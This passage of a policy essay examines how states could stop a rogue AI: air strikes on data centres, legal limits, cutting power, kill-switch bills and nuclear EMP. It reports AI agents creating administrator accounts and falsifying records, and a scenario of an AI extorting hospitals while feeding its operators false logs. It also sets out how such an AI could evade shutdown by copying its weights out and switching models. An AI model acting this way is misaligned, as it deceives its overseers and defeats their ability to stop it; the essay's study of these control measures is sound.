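The claim that the strikes were deliberate depends on Iran's own account. The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said that it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and Iranian state television gave a similar reason. That account seems sufficient to show that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites. The drone in Bahrain landed near a data centre, and its target could have been something else.

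Iran may not have been the first to strike a data centre in this war. According to unnamed sources in The Washington Times (2026), an early strike hit a data centre that handled bank transactions and was the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guard. The newspaper cites analysts who believe that both the United States and Iran attacked data centres, but it does not name the bank or date the strike. If the bank was private and the strike came before 1 March, The Intercept's claim is wrong. DroneXL's (2026) narrower claim, that no military had successfully attacked a major American cloud provider before, seems safe.

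### How the cloud coped

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to Tom's Hardware, a region should keep running if it loses any one zone. A region's zones are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. A customer who wants protection against losing the whole region has to keep a copy in another one.

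This design works well against a broken generator or an ordinary fire, which seldom affects two zones at once, but a hostile air force can knock out every building within its range. The UAE region lost two of its three zones to the same attack. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two, and Amazon had to ration new computer rentals.

Bahrain initially lost only one zone, which the design is meant to handle. Amazon shifted traffic away from it and restored basic functions in the other zones within about nine hours. But when the software company Kong tried to move its own service to those zones, critical Amazon services were not responding anywhere in the region, according to its report *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Kong therefore could not start the spare computers there.

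Customers who left the region altogether did much better. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride and delivery company, moved overnight and announced the next day that it had fully restored its services. The database company ClickHouse moved its customers to regions of their choice and stopped offering the UAE as an option. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain left after the first zone failed and before the second did, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Sentivel's copy of the status page lists 23 other Amazon regions, all working normally.

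### One region or many countries

An AI whose only copies ran in the two damaged Emirati zones would have been at serious risk of being shut down on 1 March. A drone can stop a large model by knocking out power or cooling, even if the chips are undamaged. If the only stored weights were in the same buildings, the AI would have had no better access to them than Amazon's customers had to their files. The attacker still could not have been certain of eradicating the AI, since an inaccessible drive may be intact and someone might later recover it.

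A rogue AI with copies already running in many countries would be in at least as good a position as Careem. Careem had to move its data while still serving its customers, whereas the AI would have little or nothing to move.

Amazon's customers in Bahrain had at least three weeks between the first damage and the trouble in the second zone. In Palisade Research's demonstration, an AI agent spread to machines in three more countries in under three hours, although those machines were easy targets. A bombing campaign that took weeks to get from one site to the next would give a capable rogue AI plenty of time to leave. To prevent that, the attacker would have to locate every site before the first strike and hit them all at nearly the same moment.

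Iran could also assess the damage unusually easily because Amazon published a list of failed services, which copies of a rogue AI would not do.

Data centre owners are responding to the strikes by spreading out their facilities. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UAE is considering turning its planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country. Officials have also raised the possibility of building underground. Balents describes a new Pentagon cloud contract meant to keep AI available in contested areas instead of concentrating it in a few fixed facilities. These are sensible precautions against Iran or any other state, but they would also make it harder to bomb an AI that had taken over the sites.

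### Threatening a rival's AI project

Some strategists think the possibility of such strikes could prevent a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

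Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that races to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. The possible responses escalate from spying and covert operations that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the great powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make this escalation ladder clear to one another, allow some transparency into data centres, and build data centres far from cities.

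All of this assumes a large facility whose location rivals know. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for weeks or months, and as much electricity as a town. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites, and a rival can strike it before training is finished. The owner is a government or company that would lose an investment of billions if the site were destroyed, so it has some reason to take such a threat seriously.

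Once training is over, most of this no longer holds, because a single server elsewhere can run the finished model. Bombing the site that trained it would destroy the copies there and delay a successor, but would not affect copies elsewhere. Deterrence may also fail, because the copies may not fear destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that has spread mainly as a nonproliferation problem and do not rely on strikes to deal with it. They want governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft. Their deterrent could still help against an AI that had escaped its developer's control but was still confined to its data centre. A rival would have to find out in time, though, and in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to discover what its own agents were doing to another company.

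The Gulf strikes are a poor test of MAIM because Iran wanted to punish support for its enemies' militaries, not to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They still offer a hint about how owners respond to threats. Iran published a list of 18 companies as possible targets in late March, and in October it was still threatening governments that helped AI firms. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, with higher insurance costs and some delays. But OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected share of the Emirati campus by September, so the threats may be having some effect. If owners respond mostly by dispersing and fortifying their data centres, each later threat will be less credible than the one before.

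### Why RAND left out air strikes

RAND's study of global technical options for countering a rogue AI excludes kinetic attacks because they scale poorly. That seems right, though a shortage of bombs is not the main reason. In the same war, US forces reportedly hit roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. An air force like that could hit a thousand data centres if they were all in one hostile country, near the air force's bases, and intelligence officers had already located them.

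A rogue AI's copies would probably be spread over many countries, most of them at peace with the attacker. The attacker would have to persuade or fight each country's government. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an American president who relied on air strikes would have to bomb targets at home, including in the suburbs of Washington. Balents counts more than 300 data centres in three counties of northern Virginia.

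Such a campaign would also shut down civilian services with every site it destroyed, but the attacker would gain little until almost all the copies of the AI were gone. Bombing half the sites might cause half the destruction while making the attacker only slightly safer.

Air strikes are also useful only where the owner refuses to switch the machines off or has lost control of the site, and the host government will not or cannot step in. The strongest case for a strike would be a single large facility in such a country, holding an AI that had not yet copied itself elsewhere. That strike could also be the most likely to start a war, particularly if the country had nuclear weapons.

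### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object unless it qualifies as a military objective. Buzatu sets out the test, which comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify this beforehand and, if doubt remains, treat the building as civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard its core rules as binding on all states by custom.

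Nobody has publicly established whether Amazon's Gulf sites were doing military work in March, so Buzatu leaves open whether Iran's attack was lawful. Past military use is not enough to make a site a lawful target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a site used to train a military model could be targetable during the training, but that this depends on the facts at the moment of attack.

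Many data centres serve military and civilian users from the same building. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague says that on the dominant legal view, military use can make the entire building a military objective. Even then, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also choose the least harmful feasible method. In a Just Security analysis quoted by The Intercept, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue that an attacker must limit the strike to the part of the building with the military servers if it can. In a cloud, work moves between machines and buildings, and sometimes even the provider cannot tell what a given server is doing.

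Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of digital services. If a hospital outage will foreseeably kill patients, those deaths belong in the calculation, while a day without food delivery probably does not. Lost data is harder to assess. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object". On that view, the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain might not count in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that this would leave essential civilian records with too little protection.

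Proportionality would be especially hard to satisfy in a campaign against a rogue AI. Bombing a shared data centre causes about the same civilian harm whether the AI has one copy or a thousand, but destroying one copy in a thousand brings almost no military advantage. The more copies there are, the harder it becomes to justify each strike on its own. A government could answer that the advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole, as several NATO members maintain, but it would then need a realistic plan for reaching most of the other copies.

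### Neutral hosts and an enemy without a state

In a war between states, neutral territory is off limits. A neutral state must stop the warring sides from using its territory as a base, and if it fails to end a serious violation, the injured side may claim a right to act there. It may not be a serious violation for a warring state to rent a server there. The Hague Convention of 1907 does not oblige neutrals to stop warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables, and lawyers debate how far this covers modern networks. The UAE and Bahrain hosted American forces, so their neutrality was open to dispute.

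If the enemy were a rogue AI with no state behind it, the law of neutrality might not apply. The United Nations Charter's general ban on force would still apply, so a state striking a server in another country would need that country's consent, authorisation from the Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defence. The United States and some other countries hold that self-defence permits a strike when the host country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat, a view many states reject. Even on the American view, a state would have little excuse for bombing a server that the host had offered to disconnect.

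A rogue AI probably could not be a party to an armed conflict. The law recognises conflicts between states and conflicts involving armed groups that are organised enough to carry out sustained violence and impose basic rules on their members. Many AI copies might coordinate well enough to look organised, as the OpenAI agents partly did in July. But the rules assume that the members are people, who can be ordered to obey the law and punished if they don't. No treaty gives an AI the status of a party, and no court has ruled on the question.

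If a rogue AI cannot be a party to an armed conflict, a government fighting it could not rely on the law of war, which permits some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacking a military objective. Normally, the government would have to meet the stricter standards of policing and human rights law, which allow lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to protect life. If a state directed the AI, or an armed group of humans fought alongside it, the government would be in conflict with that state or group, and the servers supporting that opponent's operations could become military objectives.

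## Cutting the power to a data centre

A government has a much easier task if the AI is running on known machines inside its own borders. It regulates the company that supplies the electricity, and the building's owner is subject to its courts, so it should not need to bomb the data centre. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether the United States could stop such an AI by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

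### An extortion scheme on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable AI that is running in an identifiable place and that no developer can shut down. They set aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model from a leading developer and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space and power. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

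By then the easier remedies have failed. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the agent. Nobody can cancel all the agent's passwords and accounts, because it has been creating new ones in the firm's name and no complete list exists.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. In July the OpenAI agents created administrator accounts for themselves and falsified some of their records. It is harder to believe that the data centre's operator would refuse to help. Modal closed off a machine that month at Hugging Face's request, and a company that learned its tenant's computers were extorting hospitals would probably do the same. But the false logs could make the operator hesitate. The tenant would be an honest business with apparently clean records, insisting there had been a mistake, and might sue if cut off.

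### Why cutting the power comes last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, starting with the least drastic.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or the firm running it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
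| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or under the AI's influence |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

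Cutting the power to a data centre is the last resort because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It would also shut down the systems of every other customer in the building.

Officials would reach the point of cutting the power only if the developer refused to act, could not act, had lost control of its own systems to the AI, or could not agree with others in time that the AI was out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these four failures should not be treated as independent, because a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance of all four happening together.

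### Who could give the order

According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), American grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and lawmakers did not write them for computing facilities that could endanger people thousands of miles away. Utilities can disconnect customers who don't pay or whose equipment threatens the network. A 2025 Texas law also requires very large new customers to be ready for a cut-off when electricity runs short. None of these rules covers a tenant that pays its bills on time but whose computers are being used to extort hospitals.

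The federal government has mostly used its emergency powers over electricity to keep the supply on. The Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president willing to interpret a statute that broadly might do the same with another to cut off a data centre. But the utility's lawyers would want to know that the order was valid before the utility cut the power.

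If private companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They regard disconnection from the grid as a weak backstop at best. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal at the fourth rung of the ladder. It would also cover more of the building's equipment than an order to the utility, because the operator controls the generators and individual racks, while the utility controls only the outside supply.

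A federal judge can quickly grant a temporary restraining order, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Courts have been approving botnet takedowns for years, but those applicants usually had weeks to prepare. Here, government lawyers would have to show that an AI was out of control, using records it might have falsified, and do so before it copied itself elsewhere. Heatmap News reports that Colgan and colleagues doubt the courts would be quick enough.

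### From the order to dark servers

Even with a valid shutdown order, somebody has to find the right building. Colgan and colleagues identify five weaknesses in such an order, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They point out that the sites where a model could run are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than the giant training centres. An internet address might lead investigators to a hosting company, whose records might lead to a customer and then to a rack, but each step depends on a company responding to their enquiries.

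There may also be more than one building to find. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a short control program that connects the model to its tools and gives it a memory. The harness can run on a different computer from the model, and if one company's model stops responding, it can switch to another's. Cutting the power to the model's servers might then only make the agent change models. The replacement might be less capable or refuse to continue the extortion, but investigators would want to shut down both the site running the model and the site running the harness.

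A utility can cut off a data centre's power in minutes, but this doesn't stop the computers. Batteries take over at once and typically carry the load for several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In northern Virginia in July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused a series of voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to their own supplies almost at once. The grid lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. A utility that deliberately disconnected a whole cluster of large sites would risk the same disturbance without stopping the servers.

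Large sites commonly store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or two at full load, and arrange for deliveries after that. A 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 27,000 litres an hour, or a road tanker's load every 75 minutes, so police could stop the resupply by closing the gate. An AI that controlled the building could make the stored fuel last longer by switching off other customers' servers. A hundred copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 need about 1.1 megawatts, just over 1% of what the site uses. If fuel use fell in proportion, two days' worth would run them for six months. Generators are less efficient at low load, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be weeks.

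Some data centres hardly need the grid. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes an expansion that runs on dozens of temporary gas turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that the company installed at least 35 turbines without the required permits. *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed the NAACP's lawsuit to proceed without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Blacking out such a site would also require shutting off its gas. More such sites are likely, since RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* describes off-grid and interim on-site power as a way for developers to get around grid connection delays.

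Two days on generators would give the AI enough time to copy itself elsewhere. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, it could send out the weights of Mistral Large 4 about twenty times, and a large data centre has much faster connections. The authorities would therefore have to disconnect the network before cutting the power, ideally by having engineers in the building unplug the cables. To disconnect it from outside, they would have to reach every company that connects the site, and the AI could escape through any connection they missed. Cutting the grid supply first might be worse than doing nothing, because it would warn the AI while leaving it running and online.

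People on site could avoid most of these problems. They could shut off the generators too, as firefighters did at Amazon's site in the UAE. If the operator cooperated, they could switch off only the AI's racks and leave the neighbouring racks with the hospital records running.

A power cut would also be far easier to verify than an air strike, because a technician can see whether a rack is drawing current. The drives would survive, which would help investigators, but so would any model weights stored on them. The operator would have to make sure that the machines did not automatically restart the AI when the power came back. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

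### Data centres and personal computers

Other specialists describe the job as much easier. Barnett and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, foresaw little technical difficulty as long as the AI stays in data centres. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI housed in a single building "could be trivially easy" and might literally mean pulling a plug.

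Most of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who cuts the power. Barnett and colleagues and Vermeer describe what engineers with access to the building could do, while Colgan and colleagues describe what officials outside it could lawfully make happen. Backup power is a serious obstacle for a utility but a minor one for the operator, who can also shut off the generators.

A common objection is that there is no single power supply to cut. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers but that powerful systems run across many. The number of servers matters only if each one holds a complete copy of the system, since a copy split across several servers may stop when any one of them does.

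Barnett and colleagues rated how ready various control measures are, and their ratings for data centres and personal computers differ widely. They saw no technological hurdles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls there, such as kill switches for the chips. They gave monitoring or restricting personal computers their lowest rating, for measures that lack working prototypes. For an AI that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyber weapons, but they don't claim that any of these would work.

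Power consumption is of little help even in finding an AI on home computers. A utility can easily spot a 100-megawatt data centre, but a gaming computer uses about as much power running a small model as it does running a game. Cutting power to a neighbourhood to stop the AI would also cut off everyone else there, and a laptop would keep running for a few hours on its battery.

Barnett and colleagues would prefer to prepare by tracking AI chips and concentrating them in a small number of registered data centres, which would considerably shorten the search for the right building. The owners of the Gulf sites are considering the opposite, spreading them out, in response to Iran's drones. A government that wants its data centres to survive an enemy attack, but also wants to be able to switch them off, will have to trade one goal against the other.

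### The kill switch proposals

Politicians have focused on the third rung of the ladder, shutting down the model. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies developing powerful AI to keep the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

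Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also make a switch compulsory but would leave it mainly with the developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). This would reduce the government's power over private companies, but it would leave the final safeguard to firms that are competing to build more powerful models.

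In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to study them. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published for AI companies in October. The practices include building ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly and watching for agents that copy model weights.

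| Proposal | Status | Who decides on a shutdown | How it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Stalled by September | Developer, or Homeland Security in an emergency | Developer uses its own controls |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Proposed | Mainly the developer | Developer uses its own controls |
| Newsom's order (California) | Panel to study the options | Not settled | Not settled |
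| Federal agencies' practices | Published, voluntary | The organisation running the agents | Technical controls, prepared and rehearsed beforehand |

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to the House bill, which requires a working means of shutting models down. But the developer holds that means, and in Colgan and colleagues' scenario the developer has no control over the copy doing the damage. The question of who decides is not really settled either. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

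Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face attack and three break-ins by Anthropic's models as reasons for the House bill. The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example, because OpenAI already had a working switch but did not know it needed to use it. A law might have helped more with the cleanup if it had led OpenAI to keep a complete list of where its models were running. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that a federal switch was very unlikely to stop such intrusions immediately. He also feared that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard.

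Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. Some Senate Republicans oppose the idea, and Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that a panel in Washington in early December was already discussing what the next Congress should do about AI risks. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

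## Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

Cutting the power to an AI requires knowing which building it runs in. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground can be used without that knowledge, because its electromagnetic pulse (EMP) reaches every circuit within line of sight almost simultaneously. This makes it the obvious weapon against an AI whose copies nobody can locate.

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who said that stopping an AI in a single building could be trivially easy, has also studied how to counter one that has spread around the world or soon will. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that this AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the US government. The AI might have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale, and might be able to keep running without human maintenance.

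Vermeer considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could carry out quickly by itself. The three he examined were high-altitude EMP, shutting down the internet, and releasing software to hunt the AI. He left out both high-powered microwave weapons and air strikes because they would be hard to scale up. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread, so preventing a crisis is most important, and governments should plan a coordinated response before one happens. He calls the analysis preliminary, and his criteria exclude measures that would need long negotiations with other countries, though these might work better.

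### A fast pulse and a slow one

The explosion gives off gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate a pulse towards the ground. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, called E1, E2 and E3.

E1 peaks within a few nanoseconds and lasts about a microsecond. At the worst-affected place on the ground, it can reach 50,000 volts per metre. Metal parts pick it up as an aerial would, so a conductor one centimetre long would receive about 500 volts, which could be enough to destroy a small component. A bigger bomb would not necessarily do more damage. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), the study on which Vermeer mainly relies, found that the strongest field on the ground depends little on the weapon's explosive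 power.

E3 is far weaker, at tens of volts per kilometre, but can last for minutes. At 35 volts per kilometre, it would put less than a thousandth of a volt across that one-centimetre conductor but 3,500 volts along a 100-kilometre power line. The resulting currents can overheat transformers and make the grid's voltage collapse, much as a severe solar storm can. E2 comes between E1 and E3 and resembles a nearby lightning strike, which power lines generally withstand.

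An attacker trying to destroy an AI's chips would therefore rely on E1, while E3 could cut off their electricity.

### The streetlights of Honolulu

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Honolulu was 1,445 kilometres away. According to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, the pulse disrupted radio stations and set off an emergency siren in Hawaii. Boatman (2022) reports in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* that it also cut communications between Kauai and the other islands.

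The damage most often cited is the failure of about 30 strings of streetlights, or roughly 1% of the lights then in use. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, investigated whether the pulse was responsible. The flash that lit up the night sky probably did not turn the lamps off by triggering their light-sensitive switches, because the switches took seconds or minutes to respond and an engineer watching from a hillside saw no lights go out. Vittitoe judged an existing estimate of the field at Honolulu, 5,600 volts per metre, to be accurate to within a factor of two. He calculated that such a field was just about strong enough to blow the protective fuses in some circuits but not in others.

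The lamps themselves survived, and repairing each string took about five minutes. During Starfish Prime, however, Honolulu received only about a ninth of the worst-case field. Vittitoe notes that the pulse would be stronger where the Earth's magnetic field is stronger, as it is over the central United States. The effect on streetlights in 1962 is also a poor guide to how a modern server would fare. A treaty signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in space, and nobody has exposed modern computers to a real high-altitude pulse.

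### Testing the grid in a laboratory

Simulators provide more recent evidence. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members earn about 90% of American electric utilities' revenue, published a three-year study of how a pulse would affect the transmission grid. Much of the work concerned digital protective relays, small computers that detect faults on power lines and disconnect the affected lines.

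EPRI exposed relays to simulated pulses and, in separate tests, sent surges into them through their cables. It then compared the levels that caused failures with those a computer model predicted during an attack. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, reports that the relays withstood direct exposure better than expected but failed at lower cable voltages than expected. The voltages predicted in the cables were also higher than expected.

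EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* estimates that a moderately powerful E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about 5% of the transmission line relays in one of the country's large interconnected grids, and a more severe pulse about 15%. E3 could black out several states, and EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* adds that E1 damage could make restoring power much harder. But EPRI found no support for the claim that a pulse would black out the whole country for years. Horton told Utility Dive that the research did not bear out predictions that nine in ten Americans would die.

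Some specialists thought this was too reassuring. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argues that EPRI judged the whole grid by its transmission lines. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) adds that EPRI assumed an E3 peak of 35 volts per kilometre, although data from Soviet tests suggest 85. The US government's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines* (2019), from the National Coordinating Center for Communications, also recommend planning for 85. EPRI acknowledged that it had not studied power stations, local distribution or customers' equipment, so the critics are right at least that its national forecast goes beyond its tests.

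### Would the pulse reach the chips?

Vermeer argues that an EMP attack would be a viable response only if the pulse did enough damage and the United States had enough suitable weapons. The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and respond, and be unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation.

The main obstacle to doing enough damage is the shielding that buildings provide. Every 20 decibels (dB) of shielding cuts the field tenfold. A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 dB, and many large data centres roughly fit this description. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends at least 30 dB for sites that can tolerate only minutes of disruption and 80 dB for those that can tolerate only seconds.

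| Protection | Field left from 50,000 volts per metre | Voltage across a 1 cm conductor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 |
| Metal-clad building (20 dB) | 5,000 | 50 |
| Shielding for critical sites (30 dB) | About 1,600 | About 16 |
| Military-standard shielding (80 dB) | 5 | 0.05 |

A server in a metal-clad building directly under the burst might therefore be exposed to a weaker field than Honolulu's streetlights were in 1962. Many modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which would help against E1.

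Cables could still carry a surge through the wall, and EPRI's relays were most vulnerable to surges of that kind. But a large data centre usually has surge protection on its power supply, and its main network links are optical fibres, which don't pick up the pulse. Proper shielding is also affordable for a company filling a building with AI chips. The government guidelines put even military-standard protection at 1% to 5% of a new system's cost if the builders plan for it from the start.

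A gaming computer in a wooden house would have much less protection than a data centre, so a pulse might work better against small models on home machines than against large ones. An unplugged drive holding the AI's weights would be harder to damage than either, because it has no long cables attached and no power running through it. Even a very successful attack would therefore probably leave some copies of the AI intact.

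If AI servers failed as often as EPRI's relays did in the severe case, 850 of a thousand copies would still be running, and doubling once would more than replace the losses. The comparison is rough because servers differ from relays and many relays in EPRI's estimate were far from the strongest field. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the real figure without setting off a pulse.

### How many bombs it would take

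By EPRI's figures, a single nuclear burst 125 miles up would expose about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, but most of that area would receive a weak field. To produce the strongest fields on the ground, the weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres (62 miles) up, and the strong part of the pulse then covers a much smaller area.

Vermeer estimates that a burst at such a height would produce at least 75% of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

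15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

This assumes that the areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. Circles can't, so even the most efficient arrangement over a continuous region would need about 20% more bursts, or around 180. Covering all the world's land would take at least 1,500.

Covering only a tenth of the world also brings back the problem that EMP was supposed to avoid, because the attacker needs to know where the copies are to choose the right tenth. The known data centres would be an obvious choice, and Vermeer assumes that the United States has or could acquire enough weapons to cover those of a single country. But copies outside the chosen areas would survive, as they would after a bombing campaign.

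The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so it might have enough for 150 bursts. It would also need warheads designed to produce a strong enough pulse and missiles that could detonate them at the right height and place. Each explosion ionises the atmosphere, and the attacker would have to wait an unknown time for it to recover before the next one. A wait of a few seconds would hardly matter, but a wait of several hours would let the surviving copies of the AI spread to places already hit, if any working computers remained there.

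### Who would suffer more

Vermeer warns that an EMP attack could cripple the computers, communications and power supplies that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. The damage would probably be uneven, because large data centres have generators and often metal walls, while many clinics, water pumps and homes have neither. The AI might also have shielded robots or backups it could use to recover.

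The dispute over EPRI's findings doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument. If the critics are right that the grid would fail more widely, a pulse would cut off more of the AI's electricity but also leave more people without water, heating and hospitals. Copies of the AI in data centres with backup generators might outlast the emergency supplies of the people trying to shut them down.

EMP would let the attackers skip locating the AI's copies, but with networks and power down across whole regions, they would find it much harder to assess whether the attack had worked. They might have to decide whether to fire again with less information than they had before the first burst.

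### What Russia or China would see

Other nuclear powers might not recognise such an attack as an attempt to stop an AI. They would detect American missiles and then lose much of their own infrastructure. Vermeer writes that without communication between governments and credible signs of American intentions, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

During the Cold War, according to the guidelines, US officials worried that the Soviet Union would use a high-altitude burst to disable US leadership and the country's ability to retaliate. A Russian or Chinese commander who saw bursts overhead would likewise have good reason to expect warheads aimed at the ground next. The commander would be under pressure to respond before the remaining communications failed.

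The United States could warn other governments beforehand, but they would have to believe the warning within hours or days, while an AI that might be able to forge messages was at large. For the attack to be safe, they would also have to consent to losing their own power grids to American nuclear weapons. If they trusted Washington enough to consent, there would be much less reason for an EMP attack, because they could switch off their data centres themselves, which would be safer for everyone and probably more effective.

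Exploding the weapons only over the United States would reduce this danger, although the effects would still reach Canada and Mexico. But it would leave every copy of the AI abroad untouched, and at home the government can instead use courts, police and engineers to disconnect machines.

### Whether to keep the option

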